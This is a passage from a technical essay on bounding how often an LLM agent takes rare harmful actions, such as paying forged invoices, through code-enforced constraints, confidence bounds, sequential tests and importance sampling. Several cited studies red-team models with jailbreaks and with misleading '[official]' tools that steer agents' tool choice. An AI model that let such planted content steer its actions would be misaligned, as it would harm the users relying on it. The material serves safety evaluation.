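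Changing the scaffold can also replace a claim that the model will complete a task with one that doesn't depend on the model. If the scaffold sends every unpaid invoice to a member of staff at 5 p.m., then every invoice that arrives before then will have been either paid or sent to a person, even if the model does nothing all day. This is weaker than "the agent pays every genuine invoice", but it may be enough for a company that mainly worries about forgotten bills.

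*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways a program can constrain a model's output. A prompt-only constraint is an instruction to the model that nothing verifies. For a code-checked constraint, the program tests each output and rejects or repairs any that breaks the constraint. A capability-bound constraint is one the system has no means to break, as when the model has no payment tool. The claim that a system never pays more than £1,000 depends on the model if the limit is only written in the prompt, but not if code checks the amount.

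Weng and colleagues studied 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. Of the constraints these systems included in their requests to the model, 67% were stated only in the prompt. The researchers identified 60 mechanisms by which a missing constraint could let a bad output cause harm, and triggered 38 of them in running systems. Small patches that enforced the missing constraint in code stopped all 38 attacks.

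The patches are good evidence that moving a constraint into code works, although the researchers tested each one against only the original attack and one variant. The mechanisms that did not trigger deserve more suspicion, because the researchers tried at most ten wordings per mechanism on a single model, and a different model might produce the bad output.

### Assumptions hidden in the specification

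A claim can look independent of the model merely because of its wording. Suppose the scaffold asks the model whether an invoice is genuine, stores the answer in a field called `genuine`, and refuses to pay unless that field is true. An engineer can then prove, for an arbitrary model, that the agent pays only invoices for which `genuine` is true. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the agent pays only genuine invoices, because an arbitrary model can set the field to true for every forgery. That conclusion also requires the assumption that the model's answers are right, which the field's name obscures.

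Checking which component sets the value of each term in the specification reveals such assumptions. If the model sets a value, that value is arbitrary too. Renaming the field to `model_says_genuine` would make the problem obvious.

Programs often use a model's verdict to decide what to do next. Weng and colleagues counted 72 such outputs, each classifying or scoring something, in 17 of the 40 systems. For example, STORM, a research agent, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No". Any other reply counts as approval, including "no" in lower case or a refusal to answer. Requiring an exact "Yes." would fix how the program reads the reply, but only testing can show how often the verdict itself is right.

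Reading the code first makes hidden assumptions harder to see, because readers tend to describe what the scaffold does instead of what it should do. Weng and colleagues therefore separated the two tasks. One AI agent listed the constraints that each call needed, based on a description of the call's purpose and without seeing the code. Another extracted the constraints that the code actually imposed. A third compared the lists, and human reviewers checked the work. To keep the first list from growing without limit, each constraint had to be justified by a concrete failure that would occur without it.

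The programs failed to fully meet 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. Some check ran both before and after the call at 82% of call sites, but only 5.3% met every necessary constraint. The percentages depend on which constraints the researchers and their AI agents considered necessary, but a gap this large is a good reason to write the claims before looking at the scaffold.

### Self-Proving models

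Some tasks allow a particularly clean split, in which the software can check each answer and the model only has to supply the evidence. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues develop this idea in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), which later appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

Let F*(x) be the correct answer to input x. The model outputs an answer y and then tries to prove it correct to a verifier V, an ordinary program written by people. V may ask questions before it accepts or rejects. It has two properties:

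**Completeness** means that there is an honest prover that makes V accept F*(x) with probability 1 for every x. **Soundness** means that for every prover, every x and every wrong y, V accepts y with probability at most s.

Soundness covers every model, including one with unlimited computing power that knows V's code. A separate property, verifiability, belongs to a particular model and a particular distribution of inputs μ. A model is β-Self-Proving if, when x comes from μ and the model generates y:

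> Pr[V accepts] ≥ β.

A β-Self-Proving model is correct with probability at least β − s, because V accepts at least a share β of its answers, and at most a share s of all its answers are both wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are wrong can be much larger than s. If s is 1% and V accepts only 2% of a model's answers, up to half of the accepted answers could be wrong.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies 1 and −1. V checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both inputs. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, 53, so none can be larger. With this verifier, s is zero, so no model can get a wrong answer accepted.

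They trained small transformers, with 6.3 million parameters, in three ways. Transcript Learning trains the model to imitate an honest prover's answers and proofs. It increases the probability of reproducing the honest transcript exactly, which can never exceed the model's verifiability. Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback lets the model write its own proofs and learn from the ones V accepts, so it needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. Annotated Transcript Learning adds intermediate steps of the calculation to the examples. The researchers tested each model on 1,000 new pairs of numbers up to 10,000:

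| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model trained only on answers was the most accurate, but a user could not tell which 0.2% of its answers were wrong. Annotation lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and let V confirm 96% of the answers. Annotated training took about 75 minutes per run, while the run with verifier feedback took more than a month. Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning converges to a highly verifiable model, but the proof assumes a concavity condition that does not generally hold for deep networks.

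If the inputs change, the 96% may fall, making the system less useful, but V still rejects every wrong answer, so the answers it accepts are no less reliable. This depends on V being a program that has been proved sound. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies verifiers that are learned from examples. The strongest kind accepts no false reasoning on most problems from a given distribution. That guarantee would still hold if a new model argued more cleverly, but it could fail if the mix of problems changed.

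The delivery check in the invoice agent has the same structure as a Self-Proving model. The model finds the delivery that an invoice refers to, and the scaffold confirms the match. Testers then only need to measure how often the model finds the right delivery for a genuine invoice. Detecting forgery in general does not fit this structure, because whether an invoice is genuine depends on what happened between two companies, and the model cannot prove that to a program that has access only to the invoice.

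## How many tests it takes to bound a rare harmful action

The scaffold cannot recognize every forged invoice, so the company has to test how often the agent pays one (harm B). Suppose it runs the agent 3,000 times and finds no such payment. The failure rate is probably low but may not be zero, and a short calculation gives an upper limit.

### The bound from a clean test

Let p be the failure rate on the test distribution D, and draw N runs independently from D. The probability that all N are clean is (1 − p)^N. If p were 1%, the chance of 3,000 clean runs in a row would be less than one in ten trillion, so a clean test is strong evidence against a rate that high. For smaller values of p a clean test is more probable, and its probability reaches 5% when

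> (1 − p)^N = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N).

This value is the 95% upper confidence bound, because if the true rate were higher, the probability of a clean test would be below 5%. For large N the bound is close to −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. With 3,000 clean runs it is 0.0998%, or about one run in a thousand. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the bound becomes about 4.6/N.

If one of the N runs fails, the bound is the value of p at which a test would have a 5% chance of at most one failure:

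> (1 − p)^N + N × p × (1 − p)^(N−1) = 0.05.

With one failure in N runs, the bound is about 4.7/N, so one failure in 3,000 runs raises it from 0.10% to 0.16%. The table gives the number of runs a team needs to bound the failure rate at each target.

| Target rate | 95%, no failures | 99%, no failures | 95%, one failure | 99%, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 299 | 459 | 473 | 662 |
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 | 6,636 |
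| 10^-6 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 6.6 million |
| 10^-9 | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.6 billion |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more test runs, while lowering the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

Clopper and Pearson published the general rule in 1934. With k failures in N runs, the upper bound is the p that solves

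> Σ C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N−j) = 0.05, summing over j from 0 to k,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose which j runs fail. For example, if the agent pays 5 of 500 forged invoices, the observed rate is 1% and the bound is about 2.1%. The formula needs no approximation, even for small samples. Many papers report a two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound, at about 3.7/N for a clean test.

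All of these numbers depend on what D contains. If the 3,000 runs use the company's ordinary invoices and one invoice in 500 is forged, the test includes only about six forgeries. An agent that pays half of the forgeries it receives would still meet a bound of 0.1% on all runs. If all 3,000 invoices were forged, a clean test would bound the share of forgeries paid at 0.1%. That is a much stronger result, although the company would need to know how often forgeries arrive to convert it into a rate per run.

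### From a rate to a period of use

A company may care more about the chance of getting through a year, or the life of the product, without a harmful payment than about the average rate of such payments. If each run has probability p of making one, the probability that T future runs are all clean is (1 − p)^T. To keep the chance of any failure at or below 5%, p can be at most about 0.051/T. For a billion runs, that limit is about 5 × 10^-11, and showing with 95% confidence that p is below it takes about 6 × 10^10 clean test runs.

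By the same calculation, any large T requires about 58 clean test runs for each future run. The invoice agent's 3,000 clean runs therefore support this promise for only 51 future runs, or two and a half days of work. Extending it to a year with 5,000 invoices would take about 292,000 clean runs.

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) shows how much a system's chance of never failing depends on the number of future runs. A nuclear plant's protection system might face 60 demands in 30 years, so even a failure rate of 10^-3 per demand gives it a 94% chance of never failing. A type of airliner might make 3.6 million flights in total, so a rate of 10^-7 per flight gives only a 70% chance. For a car model that makes 3 billion trips, a rate of 10^-9 per trip gives a 5% chance.

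### The case against testing for very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli conclude that no practical amount of testing could establish the reliability such software requires. They consider an aircraft system allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10^10 hours. A tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure, and a tester with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement would take about three times as long, even if no failures occurred during the test.

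They also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement once 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

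The other way is to have three teams each write a version of the program, then use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough requires measuring them directly, which is the original testing problem again.

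A company that adds a second language model to review the invoice agent's payments faces the same difficulty. If each model misses 1% of forgeries and their errors are independent, both will miss one forgery in 10,000. But a forgery good enough to fool one model may well fool the other, so the share that both miss could be close to 1%. It is safer to test the two together and count the forgeries that get paid.

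*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) supports this approach for agents with two stages. It compares a single Clopper–Pearson bound on the probability of failure anywhere in the run with a bound that combines separate bounds on the stages and their overlap. The single bound was lower in all 12 configurations, because each separate bound adds a margin for error.

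Butler and Finelli's argument is weaker for systems that act rarely but run quickly in tests, an exception they discuss. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second still needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives an input once a month needs 16 days. The invoice agent handles only 20 invoices a day. If a test run takes one minute and the company operates 1,000 copies, it can complete 1.44 million runs a day and could bound the failure rate at one in a million in about two days. The 6 × 10^10 runs for the billion-run promise would still take more than a century, and the company would run out of distinct, realistic invoices long before then.

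Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a parallel case in 1993 with Bayesian statistics, which treat the failure rate itself as uncertain. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The calculation in Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, starts from a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are also clean is then

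> (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

A long clean record therefore gives only about a 50% chance of another clean record of the same length. A 95% chance takes about 19 clean runs for each future run. This is fewer than 58 because the Bayesian calculation averages over the uncertainty about the rate, instead of requiring 95% confidence that the chance is at least 95%.

### Using evidence from before the test

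The uniform prior leaves out everything the assessor knows about how the system was built. Bertolino and Strigini point out that this knowledge can support predictions that testing cannot. If an assessor is 90% sure that no fault in a program could cause a given harm, the probability of avoiding that harm is at least 90% over any number of runs.

Assessors can choose priors that give the answer they want, but conservative Bayesian inference limits this freedom. The assessor commits to only a few beliefs and takes the least favorable result across all priors consistent with them. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives such worst-case probabilities for future operation without failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies related methods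 to language models.

For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the failure rate is zero and commits to nothing about the other 10%. After n clean runs, the least favorable prior puts all of that 10% on a single rate r. The chance that the next m runs are clean is then

> (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − r)^(n+m)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − r)^n).

With n and m both 3,000, the chance is smallest when r is about 0.00024, where it is 97.4%, compared with 50% from the uniform prior. For the next billion runs, however, the worst case is barely above 90%, and almost all of that figure comes from the assessor's opinion before the test.

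Such an opinion needs good support. Bertolino and Strigini consider it plausible for very simple programs that engineers have checked thoroughly, or when a formal proof rules out a particular kind of failure. The proof of the daily cap is this kind of evidence. Harm B is different because a model that samples from all possible tokens gives some probability, however small, to a call that pays a forgery. Believing that the rate is below 10^-12 would be almost as useful as believing that it is zero, but it is hard to see what could justify either belief.

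### Runs that are not independent

The formulas assume that the test consists of N independent draws from D. Suppose the company's 3,000 runs are instead 30 runs on each of 100 invoices. An invoice that causes one failure may cause many, so the runs may not be independent. If the company drew the 100 invoices independently, it can still compute a valid bound by treating each invoice as one trial that fails if any of its 30 runs fails. With no failures, that bound is 3.0%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent runs.

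This is cautious, since repeated runs add some information. When averaging over m runs per task, a common approximation of the equivalent number of independent runs is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ρ was about 78% for Sonnet's scores. At that value, 3,000 runs on 100 tasks would be equivalent to about 127 independent runs. ρ could be quite different for a rare harm. A fixed number of runs gives the best estimate of the overall failure rate when it covers as many different tasks as possible.

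Different prompts can also be too similar. If testers produce 3,000 forgeries by changing the names and amounts in ten templates, they have tested only ten kinds of forgery, and criminals may use others. Runs can affect each other through a shared memory, and a fault at the model's provider can affect many runs in one afternoon. Testers can reduce these problems by collecting forgeries from many sources, clearing the agent's memory after each run and spreading the test over several days.

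When steps depend on each other by design, the whole sequence should count as one trial. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) tested agents in sequences of ten rounds, using a generator that offered new misleading tools each round based on the agent's last choice. They counted 1,000 sequences as 1,000 trials, not 10,000.

Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when a conservative assessor allows for correlation, additional clean runs can eventually reduce confidence in a bound. One possible explanation is that a system whose failures come in rare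 clusters would also produce a very long clean streak if the test had not yet met a cluster.

### Harm that the judge misses

A person or program has to judge whether each run was harmful. If this judge detects only a share s of the harmful runs, the test measures s × p instead of the failure rate p, and the bound has to be divided by s. With s = 80%, 3,000 apparently clean runs bound p at 0.125%.

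People can review the runs the judge flags to remove false alarms, but this does not reveal harm the judge missed. Checking a random sample of unflagged runs is slow, because a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 of them without finding harm to show that at most one in a thousand unflagged runs is harmful.

Giving the judge runs already known to be harmful is more efficient. If the judge catches all 300 runs in a representative set, s is at least 99%, with 95% confidence. Dividing by 0.99 barely changes the bound on p, although the combined confidence may drop to 90% because either estimate could be wrong. The method fails if the harmful runs the judge misses in practice are of a kind that the 300 examples do not include.

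Yeon and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human ones on 200 outcomes and found 93% agreement. Changing the judge's success verdicts to failures where people rejected them moved the main bounds by at most 0.05. An error of that size is tolerable for their bounds of about 0.20 but would make a bound of 0.001 meaningless.

Where possible, testers should use cases whose correct outcome they already know. If they write the forged invoices themselves, they can find every instance of harm B by comparing their list of forgeries with the scaffold's payment log. With ordinary invoices, a forgery that fools the agent may also fool the reviewer, who would then count the run as clean.

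### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.1%. It has about a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-run test. If the developers adjust the prompt after each failed test without improving the agent, and then retest, the agent has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. A report that mentions only the last test would make the agent look safer than it is.

Littlewood and Wright met this problem in an assessment of software for shutting down a nuclear reactor. The utility company wanted to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate was at most 10^-3, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure. If the software failed, the company would fix the fault, and one proposal was then to repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright note that if the test is repeated enough times, the software will eventually pass even if nobody fixes anything.

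One proposal is a Bayesian rule that keeps the results from before a failure. To pass, the software must complete 4,602 demands without a failure. The required total rises to 6,635 demands with one failure, 8,402 with two, and so on up to 18,778 with nine. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the software must then complete another 5,635 demands without a failure, compared with 2,033 if it comes on demand 4,602. The rule does not account for the possibility that a repair introduces a worse fault.

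Using the ordinary confidence bounds in this way would be a mistake, because each further opportunity to pass raises the chance of wrongly passing the software. Software with a true rate of 10^-3 has a 1% chance of passing the initial test with no failures, but about a 1.6% chance of passing either then or at the next stage with one failure.

Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow for repeated looks. The tester chooses a rate p₀ to rule out and a lower rate q that the agent might plausibly have. After n runs with k failures, the tester computes

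> E = (q/p₀)^k × ((1 − q)/(1 − p₀))^(n−k).

E starts at 1, rises a little after each clean run and falls sharply after a failure. If the true rate is p₀ or higher, E does not grow on average, and the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check after every run, stop as soon as E reaches 20, and claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p₀.

With p₀ = 0.001 and q = 0.0001, E reaches 20 after 3,327 runs with no failures, or after 5,885 runs with one. A fixed-length test needs 2,995 runs with no failures, or 4,742 with one. The test based on E needs more runs because it lets testers continue after a failure without setting the length in advance.

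Changing the prompt creates a new agent, which needs its own test. The company can divide the permitted error between versions, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each later one. This keeps the total chance of approving any version whose rate exceeds the target below 5%. For a target of 0.1%, the first version needs about 3,700 clean runs, and each later version needs about 700 more than the one before.

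### Bounds that researchers have published

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, present C³LLM, which bounds how often a model gives dangerous help in a conversation. They took 68 harmful requests about chemical and biological weapons or cybercrime, and had language models write 100 related but milder questions for each. They linked questions with similar meanings, then sampled sequences of questions in several ways, some following these links. For each request and sampling method, they tested 50 sequences, with GPT-4o as the judge.

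In the cybercrime tests that sometimes added a jailbreak (text meant to defeat a model's safety training), the median 95% interval for the failure rate was 72.1% to 93.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0 to 7.1% for Amazon's Nova Premier. With 50 samples, 7.1% is the lowest possible upper limit for a two-sided interval, because it corresponds to zero failures. A sample of this size is therefore too small to show that harm is rare, though it can show that a model is dangerous. The 68 requests, four sampling methods and six models also produce 1,632 intervals, each with up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so up to about 80 could be wrong.

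Lumos, a programming language for writing such tests, draws independent prompts from a distribution that the tester specifies. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) used it to test models that interpret images of simulated driving scenes, with 200 samples per test. When the road was clear and the question was whether a right turn was possible, the interval for Qwen2-VL's rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. Its errors were overly cautious, because the turn was safe. Llava's errors were more alarming. Its answers about whether to brake were correct in only 19% to 30% of clear-weather scenes, and it sometimes advised driving on toward a barrier. The program that generated each scene also supplied the right answer, so no model was needed to grade the responses.

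Chaudhary and colleagues also tested whether models would reveal private email addresses, using 50 prompts per test. They used BEAVER to bound the probability of a leak over all possible answers. On average, the interval for Qwen3's chance of not leaking was 52% to 76%. When they sampled one answer per prompt at the default settings, the interval was 94% to 99%. The two intervals describe different ways of choosing outputs, so a company that changes its sampling settings cannot assume its old bound still applies.

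For agents, Yeon and colleagues report an upper bound on success rather than harm. Four small open models chose a suitable tool 71% to 77% of the time from an ordinary list. When the generator added plausible but useless tools, some marked "[official]", the 95% upper bound on choosing a suitable tool in all ten rounds fell to about 20%. This is strong evidence that the agents are vulnerable to that generator, but it does not bound how often they would do harm in ordinary use.

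*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), which studies methods for certifying that a model's error rate stays within a limit, reports smaller bounds. Depending on the method, one of 261, 361 or 409 certified configurations exceeded its limit on test data, and the paper gives upper bounds of 2.1%, 1.5% and 1.4% on the rate of such failures. These match the upper ends of two-sided intervals, whereas one-sided bounds would be about 1.8%, 1.3% and 1.2%. However, the counts combine five repeats with different random seeds. If many of the same configurations appear in every repeat, there are fewer independent trials and the true bounds are higher.

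Plain sampling also often fails to show that a rare harm can happen at all. According to *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to be safe produce harmful outputs so rarely that sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero. The paper's method instead steers generation toward harmful outputs while still giving a valid lower bound on their probability.

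## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Suppose the invoice agent pays one forged invoice in ten million. A direct test would need about 30 million runs without a failure to bound the rate at that level, and a test the company could afford would almost certainly produce no failures. Counting failures uses only whether each run did harm, but the software that runs the model also computes a probability for every token. Most of the methods in this section use those probabilities to estimate rates too low to measure by counting.

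### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws outputs from a second model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference. Fix a task x. Let P be the probabilities of the model under test and Q those of the second model. The failure rate on x is

> p(x) = Σ P(y | x) × H(x, y), summing over all outputs y,

where H is 1 if the run is harmful and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y | x) leaves the sum unchanged:

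> p(x) = Σ Q(y | x) × w(y) × H(x, y), where w(y) = P(y | x) / Q(y | x).

This is an average over outputs of the second model. The tester therefore draws N outputs from Q and computes

> estimate = (1/N) × Σ w(yᵢ) × H(x, yᵢ).

The ratio w(y) is the output's weight. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, as long as Q gives nonzero probability to every harmful output that P can produce.

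For example, suppose the model can answer a forged invoice only with "pay" or "refuse", and that it pays with probability 0.0001. The second model pays with probability 0.2, so each payment has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. If the second model pays in 210 of 1,000 draws, the estimate is 210 × 0.0005/1,000 = 0.000105. Such an estimate is typically off by about 6%. Direct sampling would need 2.5 million runs to be as accurate.

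With only two outputs, the tester doesn't need to estimate the 0.0001 because it can be read directly from the model. Real models have far too many possible harmful outputs to list. Software can compute P(y | x) for any one of them by multiplying its token probabilities, but it can't add up the probabilities of all of them.

A good second model has to do more than fail often. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If r is the second model's failure rate, then

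> relative variance = (1 − r + mismatch) / (r × N).

The relative variance is the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true rate. The mismatch is zero when the second model raises the probability of every harmful output by the same factor, as in the example, and it grows when the second model raises the probabilities of some harmful outputs more than others.

### Why long outputs make the weights unstable

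The weight of an output is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models accumulate. Suppose that at each step both models choose between two tokens that don't affect whether the run fails. The second model picks each token half the time, while the model under test picks them 60% and 40% of the time. The ratio at each step is then 1.2 or 0.8. Its average is 1, but the average of its square is 1.04, so over L steps the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.04^L. The number of samples needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion. Compared with models that match on these choices, a 50-token run needs about seven times as many samples, and a 500-token run needs more than 300 million times as many.

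The estimates also tend to be too low. After 500 such steps, the average of the product is still exactly 1, but a typical value is about 0.00004. A few very large weights make up nearly all of the average, so a test that draws none of them gives an estimate that is far too low.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) limit the problem by letting the second model write only the beginning of an answer. The original model writes the rest, so every later ratio is exactly 1. They also blend the two models' token probabilities, which keeps the second model closer to the original.

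### When the second model misses a way of failing

Suppose the agent pays forged invoices for two reasons. It accepts a copied order number with probability 0.00002 and a fake approval from a manager with probability 0.00008, so the true failure rate is 0.0001. The second model accepts copied order numbers 20% of the time, but fake approvals only once in a million runs.

In 1,000 draws, the tester sees about 200 payments with copied order numbers, each with a weight of 0.0001, and probably no fake approvals. The estimate is then about 0.00002, a fifth of the true rate. Because the weights are all equal, the calculated error is only about 6%. About one in a thousand such tests does include a fake approval, which has a weight of 80 and raises the estimate to 0.08, or 800 times the true rate. These rare overestimates make the method right on average. Its true variance here is 64 times that of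 running the original agent 1,000 times.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) observed this in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write secure code and measured how often it still wrote insecure code. In one task, direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 × 10^-4. None of those faulty programs appeared among the failures drawn from the second model. The weighted estimate was 1.3% of the counted rate, and its 95% interval, 0.8% to 2%, fell far below that rate. In another task with no overlap, the estimate was 11 times the counted rate, although that count included only five failures. Where the second model's failures included at least 90% of those in the direct count, the estimates from the same batches were between 0.8 and 1.4 times the count. A tester can't calculate this overlap without the direct count that the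 method is meant to replace.

Broadening the definition of harm can also make a second model inadequate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) lowered the toxicity score at which a generated story counted as harmful and reused samples drawn for the stricter definition. By direct count, the rate of harmful stories rose from 4.4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. The reused samples from the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate of 1.2 × 10^-4, less than half the new rate.

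An importance-sampling result is therefore an estimate, not a certificate. A tester could guard against missed failures by drawing half of the runs from the original agent, but only those runs can reveal a kind of failure that the second model never produces. Showing with 95% confidence that such failures occur in fewer than one run in a million still takes about 3 million runs of the original agent. The second model saves this work only if the tester has another reason to think it covers all the important kinds of failure.

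### Experiments with harmful answers and rare words

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreaks. When they took only the most probable answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful help on 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it did so at least once on 74%. The other four models ranged from 0.3% to 16.6% with the most probable answer, and from 18% to 99.5% with 10,000 answers. For a given model, many of these requests therefore have a small failure rate that one answer is unlikely to reveal.

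Importance sampling matched the rates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates near 10^-4 from 500 answers. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures. Even at a rate of 10^-4, 10,000 direct samples would contain only one harmful answer on average, which is too few for a reliable reference value.

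They then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning. The failure rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10^-7 with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. No one has confirmed the lower figure by counting, but direct samples from the riskiest rewordings matched the high estimates. Likewise, if the company knew the precise failure rate for one forged invoice, it would still know little about the rate for the same forgery with a different cover note.

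Yang and colleagues estimated the rates of much rarer failures, which they chose so that they could check the answers. In their main tests, a "failure" meant that a particular token appeared in a continuation of "Once upon a time". The model assigns that token a probability at every step, even when the sampling software draws a different one. Adding these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the totals over many runs, gives an accurate rate for tokens that almost never occur.

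Their study covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with outputs of up to 50 tokens. They built each second model through further training that rewarded movement toward the event and penalized departure from the original model. For single-token events with rates between 10^-8 and 10^-7 on GPT-2 Small, this method used on average more than 800 times less compute than direct sampling, including training. At 50 tokens, about 1,100 samples from the trained model replaced 92 million direct samples. The accuracy standard was loose, since estimates only had to fall within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of repetitions.

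The savings were smaller for more complicated events. The method reduced computation by at most 35-fold when three given words had to appear in order, and by at most 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For the most common of these events, it needed far more computation than direct sampling, because training the second model takes a fixed amount of computation.

The training also needs a signal that points toward the failure before any failure has occurred. For a single token, the signal can be the token's own probability. For harm B, the company might use the probability of a call to pay, since a forged invoice can't be paid without one. Yang and colleagues argue that a signal can safely include some harmless outputs, which only waste samples. Missing some harmful outputs is worse, because training then neglects them and the estimate may be too low. They use the stability of the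 weights to adjust the training, but warn that stable weights don't guarantee that the second model has covered every way of failing.

### Other ways to reach the tail

Reichherzer and colleagues' own method, ALE, extrapolates instead of relying on weights alone. It uses an earlier and a later version of the same model to define a series of models that fail increasingly often. If the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly along the series, a tester can measure the rate where failures are common and extend the line to where they are rare. One batch of 1,024 labeled outputs is enough to estimate both the starting rate and the slope, because the token probabilities show how quickly each failure becomes less probable toward the low-failure end of the series.

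Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. In the task where the weighted estimate was 1.3% of the count, the straight-line estimate was 131% of it. But the relationship is not always straight. For an earlier version of the model on that same task, the line gave five times the count, and in a different task it gave only 12% of the count. Since the same batch yields both kinds of estimate, a tester can compare them without further sampling. A hundredfold disagreement, as between 1.3% and 131%, is a clear warning. Agreement is less reassuring, because in the task where the line gave 12%, the weighted estimate was also too low, at 4%.

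Liu and colleagues propose weighted ensemble sampling, which doesn't need a second model. It pauses many partial answers at intervals, copies those that seem to be heading toward harm, and discards some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 partial answers look dangerous, and each of the 100 has a weight of 0.01. The tester can replace the two with 50 copies of weight 0.0004 each, and thin the other 98 to 50 of weight 0.0196 each. The total weight of each group stays the same. The estimate is right on average however the tester groups the answers, but a bad grouping makes it less precise. On a toxic-story event with a rate of about 10^-5, the best grouping was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, while a random one was about a fifth as efficient as direct sampling.

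Some methods need only a model's answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, turn random numbers into artificial prompts and search in stages for prompts that produce extremely long or repetitive answers. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of prompts from the stage before, four stages reach events with a probability of one in 10,000. The method gave estimates for ten open models, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from as few as 200 evaluations. But the estimates describe strings of tokens no customer would write, and Eshra and colleagues call them reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

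### From a small test to a large deployment

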